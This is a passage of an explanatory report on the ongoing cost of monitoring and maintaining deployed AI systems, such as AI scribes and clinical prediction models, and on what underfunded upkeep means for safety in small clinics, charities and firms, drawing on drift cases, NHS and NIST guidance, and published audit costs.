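# The cost of maintaining AI after deployment, and what it means for safety in clinics, nonprofits and small firms

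## What must be done to keep an AI system safe after deployment?

Maintaining an artificial intelligence (AI) system means keeping it accurate, secure and fit for its purpose for as long as people use it. For example, a clinic with three doctors might buy an AI scribe, a tool that transcribes the consultation from a microphone and uses a language model to draft the medical note. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs. The clinic has paid for a subscription and perhaps an afternoon of training, and may well believe that the expensive part is over.

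In England the national health service has set out what comes next. Under NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, the clinic has roughly the following work from the first day of use:

- Doctors review and approve every note before anyone acts on it.
- Someone audits a sample of notes, reads the incident reports and keeps the log of known hazards current.
- Someone checks whether the scribe copes with regional accents, speech impairments and patients who speak English as a second language.
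- Staff learn to use the tool, and learn again when an update changes it.
- Someone looks at each new function and works out whether it turns the product into a medical device, which would bring it under stricter law.
- Someone handles data storage, patients' requests for their own records, and security updates.

NHS England also wants the clinic to collect and analyse its own monitoring data, independently of the manufacturer's. A clinic that lacks the skills for the safety paperwork can ask its integrated care board, the regional NHS body, for help.

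It is much less clear how long this work should take. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes, 13 of which deal with scribes directly. The issuers of those 13 agree that the clinician must check the note, but few state how long a careful check takes or how a clinic should protect time for it.

The law adds to the clinic's share of this work. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to NHS organisations, NHS England and the medicines regulator confirmed that some scribes that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes fall outside medical device law. The makers of these scribes therefore don't have the legal duty that medical device makers have to monitor their products after sale, although NHS safety standards for suppliers still apply. The organisation that uses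 the scribe remains responsible for using it safely.

### Who does the work, and what it consists of

The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use in its own work. The company that sells the scribe is the vendor, which supplies the system and usually controls its updates. (EU law calls the party that develops a system, or markets it under its own name, the provider.)

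Monitoring means repeatedly checking, after deployment, whether a system still works, whether people use it as intended and whether it does harm. Maintenance is monitoring plus the work it leads to: correction, retraining, updates, security fixes, staff training and, if necessary, withdrawal. A clinic that spends its whole maintenance budget on monitoring cannot pay to fix the problems it finds.

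Ordinary software monitoring covers things like speed, downtime and error messages. An AI system can do well on all of these while its output gets worse. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) call such failures silent because they produce no software error.

An AI system can become less accurate after deployment because the data or setting has changed since the vendor built or tested it, which is called drift. For example, an AI scribe may do worse when a clinic takes on the residents of a care home, many of them hard of hearing, even though the scribe itself has not changed. Updates, which do change the system, can also affect accuracy. Atiku cites testers at a digital health centre in south-west England who found that suppliers' accuracy was inconsistent over time because the suppliers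 regularly update their algorithms. The deployer may be unable to tell which version wrote a given note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes in *One note in three* and could not get a version identifier for any of them.

Noticing either problem requires labels. A label is the correct answer for a case, usually supplied by a person, and the deployer judges the AI's output against it. In the pilot project described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months and checked 356 of them (4.7%) for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if left uncorrected. Labelling a note takes this kind of reading, and for most errors the reader has to be a clinician.

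It is unsettled how developers and adopting organisations should split the work. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the developer track drift and system stability while the adopting organisation looks after workflow safety and patterns of use. It adds that waiting for complaints is unlikely to be enough. All but two of the paper's authors work for Google, so the proposal largely reflects a vendor's view of its own responsibilities.

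An under-resourced organisation is one that uses AI but has no staff or recurring budget for checking it. Small clinics, charities and small firms are typical examples, though a small practice would not count if its manager had two paid hours a week to check its AI scribe. Most research on upkeep comes from hospitals, so claims about charities and small firms rest largely on analogy with health care. The analogy may be poor, because a bad sentence in a grant application drafted by a chatbot is likely to do a charity less harm than an allergy missing from a medical record could do a patient.

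### The six categories in NIST AI 800-4

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on this kind of work, NIST AI 800-4, in March 2026. Its authors, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sort monitoring into six categories, which they admit overlap. Applied to the clinic and its scribe, the categories come out roughly like this:

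| Category | Question | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | A doctor compares a sample of notes with the consultations and counts missing allergies |
| Operations | Does the service stay consistent? | The manager logs the mornings when the scribe stalls or fails to write to the record |
| Human factors | Are the outputs good and clear to the people who use them? | Someone looks at whether doctors still correct drafts or have begun to sign them unread |
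| Security | Is the system open to attack or misuse? | The IT contractor checks who can open the stored recordings |
| Compliance | Does the system meet laws, standards and guidelines? | The manager confirms that patients receive notice and that the vendor deletes recordings on time |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Someone asks whether patients with limited English end up with worse records wherever clinics use the product |

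A three-doctor clinic could make some attempt at most of these, but it cannot track large-scale impacts because it sees only its own patients.

Rao and colleagues drew their categories from a review of 87 papers and three online workshops they held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 federal staff, another had 26 outside experts, and the third, a meeting of NIST's AI Consortium, had 157 people. (Those figures add up to 216, although the report gives the total as over 250.) Two reviewers then sorted the attendees' remarks by theme, working from notes because nobody recorded the sessions. At the consortium meeting, about 84 people described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms, with some choosing more than one role. None of the roles distinguished small organisations from large ones, and the report is most relevant to frontier generative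 systems. It is decent evidence of what specialists find hard, but weak evidence about small clinics and even weaker evidence about food banks.

Several attendees named the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring" as a barrier. Attendees said that organisations may avoid monitoring because of the expense, that costs rise when a human has to be involved, and that long tasks carried out by AI agents are a particular strain. They also reported trouble hiring qualified experts and training existing employees. One warned that an organisation without enough expertise could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence", which may be harder to notice from inside than a lack of money. In the literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed, researchers describe labels as often late, costly or unavailable. The report gives no figures for any of these costs.

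It also leaves open who should do the monitoring, how to reduce the burden on the customer, and when an AI feature in a commercial product is too small a change to need monitoring. The last question matters to small firms because much of their AI may arrive as new features in software they already rent.

### What predictive models, generative tools and agents each need

How much checking a system needs depends a good deal on what it produces. A predictive model produces a score or a class, such as the chance that a patient will miss an appointment. Labels are often easy to get, because the patient either turns up or doesn't. The deployer has to check the incoming data (a renamed field in the booking software can ruin the score), the accuracy of the predictions, and whether that accuracy holds for different groups of patients.

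A single accuracy figure can mislead. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies and reports on clinical AI after development. One study showed that a model can keep ranking patients in about the right order while its stated probabilities become inaccurate. Another showed that a successful model can appear to get worse because staff act on its warnings. For example, if a receptionist phones everyone the model rates at high risk of missing an appointment, more of them will come, and the model's predictions will look wrong even though they were useful. A clinic that retrained the model on those results could make it worse.

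When a generative tool such as the scribe writes a note, later events won't show whether the note was right, so somebody has to compare it with what the patient said. Naveed and colleagues list correctness, relevance, faithfulness to the source, toxicity and compliance with policy among the things to check. If the tool looks up documents before it answers, the deployer should check the search and the writing separately to tell a failed search from a badly written answer.

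*A prebill control plane for record integrity* contains a concrete measure, meant for hospital inpatient records. A reviewer takes a sample of finished records and marks each factual statement as supported, unsupported or indeterminate. The unsupported-statement rate is

unsupported ÷ (supported + unsupported),

with the indeterminate statements reported separately. If a reviewer goes through 400 statements and finds 376 supported, 12 unsupported and 12 indeterminate, the rate is 12 ÷ 388, or about 3.1%. When the rate passes a limit fixed in advance, or keeps rising from its baseline, the hospital reviews the configuration, narrows the tool's use or pauses it. The reviewers' standard has to stay the same from one sample to the next. Fox and colleagues found that the share of notes with a verified failure ran from 28% to 97% depending on how strictly the reviewer judged.

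A deployer can save labour by having a second AI model do the reading, but that model can also change, so people still need to label some cases. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that the judging model regularly re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled, which reveals changes in the judge. Clinicians should also review fresh cases, because the fixed set cannot show whether the judge is reliable on current patients.

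An agent plans a series of steps and uses other software to carry them out, for instance to order a blood test. The deployer has to examine these steps as well as the end result, because checking only the result can miss a loop, an invalid command or, as Naveed and colleagues point out, a correct answer that the agent reached through an unsafe action. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) also raises the questions of which tools the agent may use, which actions need a person's approval, what the log must contain, and who answers for harm. For an agent that works inside health records, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) calls for live user feedback, technical monitoring, cost tracking and controlled experiments before any engineering change goes live.

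A clinic that buys an AI note-taker may later have to supervise an agent it did not choose. NHS England expects scribes to take on more advanced actions, such as ordering medicines and diagnostic tests, and wants contracts to let the deployer manage changes in function when the vendor updates the model. The clinic may have budgeted only for supervising a note-taker, or not budgeted for supervision at all.

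### The thesis as a chain of three links

All this work might turn out to be cheap, or somebody else might do it, or neglecting it might do little damage. The thesis that the cost of maintenance decides how safe AI is in under-resourced organisations needs all three of these claims to hold:

- The cost link: upkeep costs money for as long as the system is in use.
- The budget link: small organisations cannot pay for it.
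- The harm link: unpaid upkeep causes harm.

Records of staff hours and spending that continue well after launch would support the claim that keeping an AI system safe adds ongoing costs for the organization using it. The claim would be wrong if vendors did the work within the ordinary subscription price, or if software did nearly all of it. Naveed and colleagues found that tools largely automate the detection of problems, but people still put substantial effort into setting up the monitors, investigating the problems detected and responding to them. This gives some reason to doubt full automation, though the effort could still be small for a simple tool with few users.

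The claim that under-resourced organisations don't pay to check their AI is informative only if it means that they couldn't afford to. If "under-resourced" just means having no budget for checking, the claim is true by definition. Good support would be a comparison of real maintenance costs with real budgets, or cases where small organisations started monitoring once a funder paid for it. Organisations that have money to spare but still don't monitor would count against it, since they would point to ignorance, weak incentives or the lack of anyone in charge. So would poor organisations that manage with a light routine. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) writes that small practices typically lack the capacity for formal evaluation, but suggests that clinicians write their own version of one note in 20 before they look at the AI's draft. For a doctor with 20 patients a day, that is one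 extra note a day, though it is unclear whether doctors would keep it up. The hospital evidence is mixed on the cause. El Arab and colleagues report constraints that include staffing, contracting, incompatible systems and poor data linkage, and money would fix some of these faster than others.

The link between a lack of monitoring and harm needs the most evidence. Ideally, someone would compare similar organisations that use the same system, some with monitoring and some without, and count the injuries, wrong decisions and near misses in each. Without that comparison, researchers have to show separately that systems get worse in use, that the decline hurts people, that monitoring would have caught it in time, and that somebody would then have acted. Systems that stay accurate for years without attention would weaken the link, and El Arab and colleagues include one study in which performance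 held steady while the clinical setting changed. Harms present from the first day would also weaken it, because they are failures of testing before purchase. The comparison also has to include what the organisation would do without AI, since tired doctors also leave things out of notes.

There is little direct evidence that monitoring works. The review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 describe tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live production. If monitors often miss the failures that matter, an organisation could pay for all the upkeep its AI system needs and be hardly any safer.

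Saying that upkeep "decides" safety is also a strong claim. If it is true, then among organisations using AI for similar tasks, spending on maintenance should account for more of the difference in safety than the choice of product does. Even if organisations can't afford upkeep and neglecting it does harm, it could still explain only a small part of why AI is safer in one clinic than in another.

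## How does an AI system become unsafe when nobody maintains it?

The link between poor maintenance and harm depends on AI systems getting worse when nobody maintains them. This can happen because the patients or the data change, because someone alters a form or a software connection, because users stop checking, because nobody installs a security fix, or because a company withdraws the model underneath the product. The evidence is good for the first two causes and much weaker for the rest. Nearly all of it comes from large health systems that employ analysts, which is partly why anyone knows about these failures.

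### Changed patients and data

At the University of Pennsylvania's health system, an algorithm estimates each cancer outpatient's chance of dying within 180 days. Since January 2019 doctors have received a prompt to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes with patients whose estimated risk is above 10%. Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, examined 237,336 appointments from 2019 and 2020. Before the pandemic, the algorithm flagged 58.8% of the patients who went on to die within 180 days. From June to December 2020 it flagged 42.3%.

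The patients' ages, other illnesses and overall death rate were similar in both periods, but they were having fewer blood tests. The share of appointments with no recent lab test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%, and in the later period the average predicted risk was 1.5% for those appointments, against 14.0% for the others. Some of that gap is expected, since doctors order more tests for sicker people. But when a very sick patient skipped a test for fear of infection, the missing result probably lowered the score as if the patient were well. Parikh and colleagues regard these skipped tests and the growth of telemedicine as likely causes, but can't rule out others. The pandemic could also cause errors in the other direction, and they cite a different predictive model whose alerts rose by 43%.

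News reports usually give a smaller figure for the decline. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* reports that the algorithm became "7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die". That number probably comes from a different measure, the share of appointments flagged as high-risk, which fell by 6.8 points (from 35.0% to 28.2%). Fewer flags do not necessarily mean less accuracy. The share of deaths that the algorithm predicted fell by 16.5 points, so the 7-point figure understates the loss on the measure that matters most for the prompts.

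The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), reports no marked decline in two other measures, calibration (whether about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk die) and overall discrimination (how well the scores rank patients by risk). *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* reports the same pattern in models that predict death after surgery. The standard ranking score barely moved for some of the models, while the trade-off between catching deaths and raising false alarms became drastically worse.

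A routine technical check found the Pennsylvania problem, according to Scientific American. An individual doctor could hardly have noticed it, because doctors also get no prompt when a patient is at low risk. An analyst with the log of scores could have seen within weeks that the number of flags was falling, without knowing which patients had died. Confirming that the algorithm was missing deaths takes at least 180 days, because someone has to wait to see who dies. For patients seen in June 2020, that means December, by which time the scores were already returning to normal.

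A decline can also look worse than it is. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied an algorithm that US veterans' hospitals use to predict who will be hospitalised or die within 90 days. They looked at the tenth of veterans with the highest scores. Between 2016 and 2020 the share of this group who really were hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and they estimate 18,288 additional false positives. That share depends on three quantities:

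share of flags that are correct = (share of bad outcomes caught × rate of bad outcomes) ÷ share of people flagged.

The algorithm flagged 10% of people by design and caught about 48% of the bad outcomes in both years, so it was about as good at finding veterans in trouble as before. The rate of bad outcomes fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, which accounts for nearly all of the decline. A manager deciding where to send nurses still needs to know this, though the problem is milder than the one in Pennsylvania.

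### Changed forms and software connections

UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, began using an AI scribe in June 2024. The old note template automatically listed the diagnoses the doctor had entered during the visit, as a reminder to document each one. Staff left this list out when they connected the scribe to the record system, partly to simplify the template and partly because the AI would write its own assessment. The accuracy of diagnosis-code documentation, roughly how well the diagnoses in the note match the visit's official list, fell from an average of 79% to 35%. It returned to 80% after UW Health put the list back and retrained users, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025).

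The scribe itself had not malfunctioned. The fault dates from the initial set-up, so it is a case of bad installation more than decay. But editing a template in the third year of use could cause the same failure.

UW Health found the problem because people compared notes with diagnosis lists for 797 visits. An automated system also tracked how often doctors used the scribe, how long they spent on notes and how much they worked after hours. All three measures worsened in the four weeks when the problem surfaced, but the changes were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. A clinic that relied only on these measures would probably have missed that the quality of its coding had fallen by more than half.

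Professional coders spent a total of 598 hours on this kind of review. UW Health considered that unsustainable for a larger group of doctors, so it built a language-model reviewer to take over. The reviewer's overall scores closely tracked the coders' (a correlation of 0.97), but it found only about two thirds of the individual codes the coders found.

A small clinic could notice a drop this large by reviewing 20 notes, without spending 598 hours. If each note either matches its diagnosis list or doesn't, the reviewer would expect about 16 matches before the template change and seven after it. Whoever handles the billing could do this within days of the change. Otherwise, the first sign may be rejected insurance claims, which can take weeks or months to arrive.

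Changes of this kind have long caused trouble. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance*, note that a change of record system in 2008 coincided with a sudden loss of accuracy in models that predicted deaths in critical care. Scientific American gives another example, a hospital's switch to a different lab provider. Somebody knows the date of such changes in advance, so they are much easier to check for than a slow shift in patients. But the IT contractor who changes the connection may not know that an AI system depends on it.

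### Users who check less

Even if an AI scribe's drafts stay just as good, the notes in the record will get worse if doctors stop correcting the drafts, because the doctor's review is the main safeguard. Nobody seems to have followed a clinic over time and shown that its staff checked less and missed more, but El Arab and colleagues list signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, among the failures in the studies they reviewed.

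Research outside clinics gives some support. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an AI system for literature reviews. After a short session, 22 of 63 participants reported high trust in AI summaries they had not checked, even though the software made them stop at checkpoints. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed participants in three waves and concludes that their trust in AI outgrew their ability to verify its answers. But trusting a tool is different from failing to check it. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that earlier work had not directly tested whether trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot use, and suggests that some people may check answers out of habit, however much they trust the tool.

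The clinical evidence on whether clinicians keep checking AI drafts carefully is ambiguous. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, a German controlled study, reports that the average number of revisions fell from 1.36 to 1.26 after physicians began using AI, and from 1.27 to 1.23 in the group without it. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The paper treats the fall as a hopeful sign that AI did not add to the work of review, but revisions would also fall if reviewers had started to skim. Clinicians at UCI Health, another hospital system, were plainly still reading the drafts. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, cite an analysis that counted 1,804 word-level edits to the AI drafts from 200 visits.

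The vendor is best placed to notice a change because, as Ekstrom observes, vendors routinely collect data on how much clinicians revise drafts. A practice manager with access to the same log could see within a month or so that doctors were signing more drafts unchanged. To find out why, the manager would also need to have a sample of finished notes checked for errors. If the notes are as accurate as before, the drafts have probably improved, but if errors have increased, the doctors are missing things.

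### Security flaws that nobody patches

An AI scribe with a security hole can still write good notes, so checking its output won't reveal the problem. According to the security firm VulnCheck, the bodies that catalogue software flaws recorded more than 100,000 between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*). VulnCheck says researchers found most of them with the help of AI.

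When a software maker releases a fix, the organisations that use the software have to install it. Olivier (2026), in *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier*, reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in July 2026, up from 309 a year earlier, and that Microsoft disclosed 642, almost five times as many as in July 2025. Olivier adds that AI has left organisations less time to install the fixes.

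These totals greatly overstate the danger to any one clinic. According to *Les failles de sécurité détectées par l'IA ne s'avèrent pas plus faciles*, VulnCheck found that attackers had used only 1.3% of the flaws discovered by AI, about the same rate as for other flaws. If that rate held for all 100,000, attackers would use about 1,300 of them, or roughly four new ones a day across all the world's software. A three-doctor clinic runs a tiny part of that software, but nobody there can tell in advance which flaws will matter, so the sensible policy is to install nearly every update promptly.

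A lack of maintenance does damage in the time between a fix's release and its installation. In October 2026 attackers began to exploit a flaw in Node.js and .NET, which are both commonly used to build web software, although a fix was already available. Claessens (2026), in *Node2Shell*, reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, urged organisations to update at once. This case concerns web software in general, and comparable accounts of a small clinic or charity losing data through an unpatched AI tool are hard to find.

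A missing patch should be the easiest of these problems to detect. Anyone who can compare the installed version with the fixed one can spot it the day the fix is announced, without patient data or clinical skill. How much the deployer has to patch depends on the product. With a subscription AI scribe, the vendor patches the servers and the clinic maintains its own computers and phones. A charity that runs an open-source chatbot on its own server has to patch everything.

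### Withdrawal of the underlying model

Many vendors build their products on a language model rented from another company. When that company retires the model, the vendor must switch to another, and the instructions and safeguards it tuned for the old model may not work as well on the new one. The clinic could effectively end up with a different scribe under the same name. If the vendor closes, the clinic may have no working product.

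The least documented mechanism is a model maker retiring a model that someone else's product depends on. Wang and Wang looked for evidence on what happens when hospitals give up AI tools for documentation, scheduling and similar work, and found only one direct case of permanent withdrawal. A government hospital in Southeast Asia launched an information chatbot in December 2023 and shut it down in February 2025 because few people used it and other systems did much the same job. Wang and Wang also cite a survey in which NHS sites that had lost an AI tool for reading chest X-rays reported logistical burdens, but only 21.4% of those surveyed responded. Neither case involved this kind of retirement, so the claim that it makes systems unsafe is based on reasoning rather than observed failures.

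The vendor would normally know about such a change well before it happens. The deployer might know only if the vendor tells it, and some vendors change a system without telling anyone. Such a silent update reportedly preceded the failure of the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa in 2023. A clinic that kept a few test recordings could run them through the scribe again and compare the new notes with the old ones in an afternoon at most. But it has to make the recordings before the change and have a reason to repeat the test.

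### Systems that stay stable, and updates that help

Some systems hold up well without attention. *High Time for Pathology AI* traces the sometimes-quoted finding that 91% of AI models degrade over time to a study of 128 combinations of models and datasets across several fields, and explains that the figure doesn't estimate how many pathology tools will get worse.

Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, followed a model in Amsterdam that predicts whether a blood culture from an emergency patient will grow bacteria. Over 12 months and 3,035 visits, they plotted its accuracy on a control chart, a graph with limits calculated from a measure's own normal variation. Accuracy stayed within the limits throughout 2021 and 2022 study period, while the hospital kept changing its COVID-19 rules and treated hundreds of COVID-19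 patients, a group missing from the model's training data. The model's average AUC was 0.78, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen patient with a positive culture a higher score than a randomly chosen patient with a negative one 78% of the time.

This is good evidence that decay isn't inevitable, but weaker evidence that nothing changed. With about 250 visits and 34 positive cultures a month, the monthly AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 through ordinary variation, so a moderate decline could go unnoticed. A small clinic with far fewer cases would find it even harder to tell a real decline from noise.

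The veterans' algorithm also showed no significant drift from 2016 to 2018, and some systems that did decline recovered without help. The Pennsylvania scores began to normalise in late 2020, presumably because patients returned to their usual tests. In *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model*, another model that predicts deaths among cancer patients lost accuracy in late spring 2020 and improved again over the summer. In such cases, an organisation that did nothing would have regained its old accuracy, but its model would have missed some patients in the meantime. Hurriedly retraining the model on pandemic data might have fitted it to conditions that were about to end.

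Updates can also make a system safer with no effort from the deployer. Web browsers install many of their own security fixes, and a vendor that moves its scribe to a better language model may give every customer more accurate notes. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models for hospital patients with COVID-19 that monitor and update themselves. Many small organisations probably already benefit from vendors' improvements. But there are few measurements of how often an update helps or hurts a particular deployer, so the size of this benefit is about as uncertain as that of the harm from bad updates.

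### Lost accuracy and harm to people

The figures from Pennsylvania, the veterans' hospitals and Wisconsin measure how well a system's output or a note matched a correct answer, not how many patients were injured.

The Pennsylvania case comes closest to showing harm to patients. Parikh told KFF Health News, whose article Scientific American carried, that the tool failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that might have spared a patient unnecessary chemotherapy. The harm is plausible and possibly serious, but measuring it would require finding out how many of those patients had the conversation anyway, and whether the others received treatment they would have refused. Doctors who knew their patients well may have started many of these conversations without a prompt.

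The effect on the veterans is even less clear. In an interview with HMP Global Learning Network, Parikh said that among high-risk veterans receiving palliative care, the proportion who were false positives rose from 61% to 69%. But he also pointed out that palliative care can help people who are not about to die. Some of the false positives may therefore have benefited. At UW Health, the most direct risk was to the hospital's income, since insurers can refuse to pay for a diagnosis that the note doesn't support.

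The lack of measured harm is only weak evidence that little harm occurs. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that people seldom report adverse events involving medical devices. Reports may well be even rarer for AI scribes that device law doesn't cover. A clinic that doesn't monitor its system also can't trace a patient's bad outcome to an error in a note, so the organisations that do the least maintenance will tend to record the fewest harms.

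The harms from hospital AI for which researchers have strong evidence often have causes other than decay. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) separates documented failures from potential risks. One of the main documented failures it lists is a widely used algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were, and so selected fewer than half as many of them for extra care as a corrected version would have. This error was part of the algorithm's original design and did not result from drift.

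## What does monitoring cost, and why is it dearer per case for a small organisation?

Very few organisations have published what it costs them to monitor an AI system, and economic studies of medical AI often omit this cost. Wang and Wang cite a 2026 review in which Godoy Junior and colleagues examined 117 economic evaluations. Only 28% reported the cost of putting the system in place, and 57% reported the cost of running it.

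The published costs are also hard to compare because some researchers count hours, some put a price on those hours, and some count the money the organisation paid out.

### Hours worked, the value of those hours, and cash

Wang and Wang distinguish between observed work, labour value and cash spending. Suppose a practice manager spends two hours a month comparing AI-drafted notes with what the patients said. The observed work is two hours. If the manager earns £20 an hour, the labour value is £40, which is roughly the value of the other work the manager could have done in that time. The cash spending could be nothing if the manager fits the work into a salaried week, £40 if it requires paid overtime, or several hundred pounds if the practice hires a consultant instead.

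Upkeep by salaried staff doesn't appear in the accounts as a separate cost, so a clinic can lose a lot of time to it and still believe it is free. The same confusion can make an AI tool's savings look larger than they are. If the tool saves a nurse an hour, the hospital doesn't save an hour's wages unless it cuts overtime, employs fewer nurses or treats more patients. Wang and Wang examined 12 hospital deployments and found plenty of evidence about who did the extra work, but they found information on cash spending for only two, and it was partial.

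### What the published figures include

One of those two deployments is at three hospitals run by Taipei Medical University, where Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro drafts the handover document that nurses complete for each patient at the end of a shift. In *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the hospitals' logs from the month before the change with those from the three months after it. They estimate that the tool saved 474 to 981 staff hours a month, a labour value of US$4,740 to US$9,810 at US$10 an hour. The hospitals paid US$1,871 to US$2,464 a month to use the model. Chen and colleagues note that the labour value isn't a budget saving unless staffing or overtime falls.

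The monthly payment covers only use of the model. It does not cover the IT staff who connected the model to a dozen or so parts of the patient record, the nursing specialists who tested the prompts, or anyone who fixes faults. In testing, for example, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded, so the team stopped using it for vital signs and had the software display the original readings.

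The estimate of hours saved is less reliable and may well be too low. Chen and colleagues multiplied the time saved per document by the number of inpatients, about 22,000 a month, but the nurses completed about 109,000 documents a month. At the average saving of 63 seconds per document in their statistical model, the total would be closer to 1,900 hours a month. On the other hand, they had only one month of data from before the change, when nurses often paused a document to deal with a patient, which would have lengthened the recorded times.

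Based on the logs, the model cost about two US cents per document. Nurses then spent an average of one to 2.2 minutes reviewing and correcting each draft, depending on the hospital and shift, which is worth 17 to 37 cents at US$10 an hour. The human check therefore cost roughly 10 to 20 times as much as the AI. Nurses changed between 51% and 86% of the drafts. The model's cost per document also rose between October and December 2024, as the monthly payment increased by about a third while the number of documents increased by 4%.

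The most detailed figure for what it would cost a hospital to check whether the drafts are getting worse comes from Stanford. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit of two models that estimate a patient's risk of dying within a year, so that doctors can discuss the patient's wishes in good time. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, made one of the models, and Stanford built the other. The audit took 115 staff hours over eight to 10 months.

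Scientific American gives the 115 hours as the time needed to audit both models, but it is the average for one clinical setting. Lu and colleagues worked in three settings, and spent 145 hours on primary care, 111 on hospital medicine and 88 on inpatient cancer care, or 344 in all. The primary care audit, which covered only the Epic model, is the closest to a small clinic's situation. Its hours went on the following tasks:

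| Task in the primary care audit | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| Processing and analysing the data | 41 |
| Organising gifts of chocolate for doctors, to encourage replies | 26 |
| Asking the doctors for labels | 25 |
| Calculating how many patients the audit needed | 25 |
| Getting ethics approval to link doctors with their patients | 9 |
| Doctors' answers, and recording them | 9 |
| Surveying the people who would decide whether to use the model | 8 |
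| Extracting the model's predictions and presenting the results | 2 |

The labels themselves took about a minute each. For each of up to five patients, a doctor said whether they would be surprised if the patient died within two years. The answers were quick because they were guesses, and Lu and colleagues cite an analysis of 16 studies in which similar questions identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who went on to die. Waiting to see who died would have given much better labels, but would have taken two years.

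A three-doctor practice wouldn't need the 51 hours spent requesting labels and handing out chocolates, because its doctors could quickly agree among themselves. Lu and colleagues also estimate that 45 of the 145 hours went on reworking code and slides, which they wouldn't have to do again. That leaves roughly 50 hours for a repeat audit. But much of that work needs someone who can extract data and write analysis code, and small practices rarely employ anyone who can. Stanford mostly used the time of existing staff, whereas the practice would probably have to pay an outsider for the same hours.

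On the cancer wards, the doctors judged 13 cases involving Hispanic men (with their race recorded as "Other") to be at high risk of death. The Epic model flagged none of them, which an organisation would not have known without the 88-hour audit.

The Stanford audit was a single exercise, but a modelled estimate from Canada covers a full year of running costs. Idoko, Paudel and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, estimated what a hospital would spend to develop and run its own model for spotting blocked arteries in stroke patients' brain scans. Running it would cost 188,338 Canadian dollars (CAD) a year, made up of CAD 96,610 for cloud hosting and CAD 91,728 for one full-time engineer to monitor, maintain and retrain the model. Idoko and colleagues based these figures on list prices and typical wages, and they say their aim was to demonstrate a costing method, so the total is an illustration and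 not an amount a hospital has paid. About half of it is hosting, which the hospital would need even if nobody checked the model.

Their figures still give a sense of scale. The model would save CAD 54.65 per patient, mainly because specialists would spend less time interpreting scans. It would have to handle about 3,992 patients to cover its first-year costs, including development, and about 3,450 a year after that to cover running costs alone. Idoko and colleagues consider this achievable at a volume of 5,000 patients, which is the number of strokes in all of Alberta. A single hospital would have to treat more than two thirds of them to break even. In their pessimistic scenario, the model was still losing money after five years.

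Large institutions also seem to find upkeep expensive. *Mayo AI chief* (Diaz, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the chief AI officer of the Mayo Clinic, one of the largest American hospital groups, was finding maintenance costs for clinical AI "far higher" than expected. The gap depends as much on what Mayo expected as on the costs themselves, but Mayo apparently underestimated them despite having more experience than almost any other institution. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems grappling with AI costs*, the chief health information officer at Yale New Haven Health described AI tools as "not already budgeted costs". Executives' comments can't replace a set of accounts, and comparable figures from charities and small firms are even harder to find than those from hospitals.

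### Why the cost per case rises as the organisation shrinks

Some of these costs grow with the number of cases and others don't. Each extra handover document in Taiwan costs two more cents and another minute or two of a nurse's time. But the analyst who writes the code for an audit does the same work whether the model has scored 2,000 patients or 200,000. If F is the fixed cost for a year (the part that stays the same however many cases there are), N is the number of cases in that year, and v is the additional cost of each case, then

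cost per case = F ÷ N + v.

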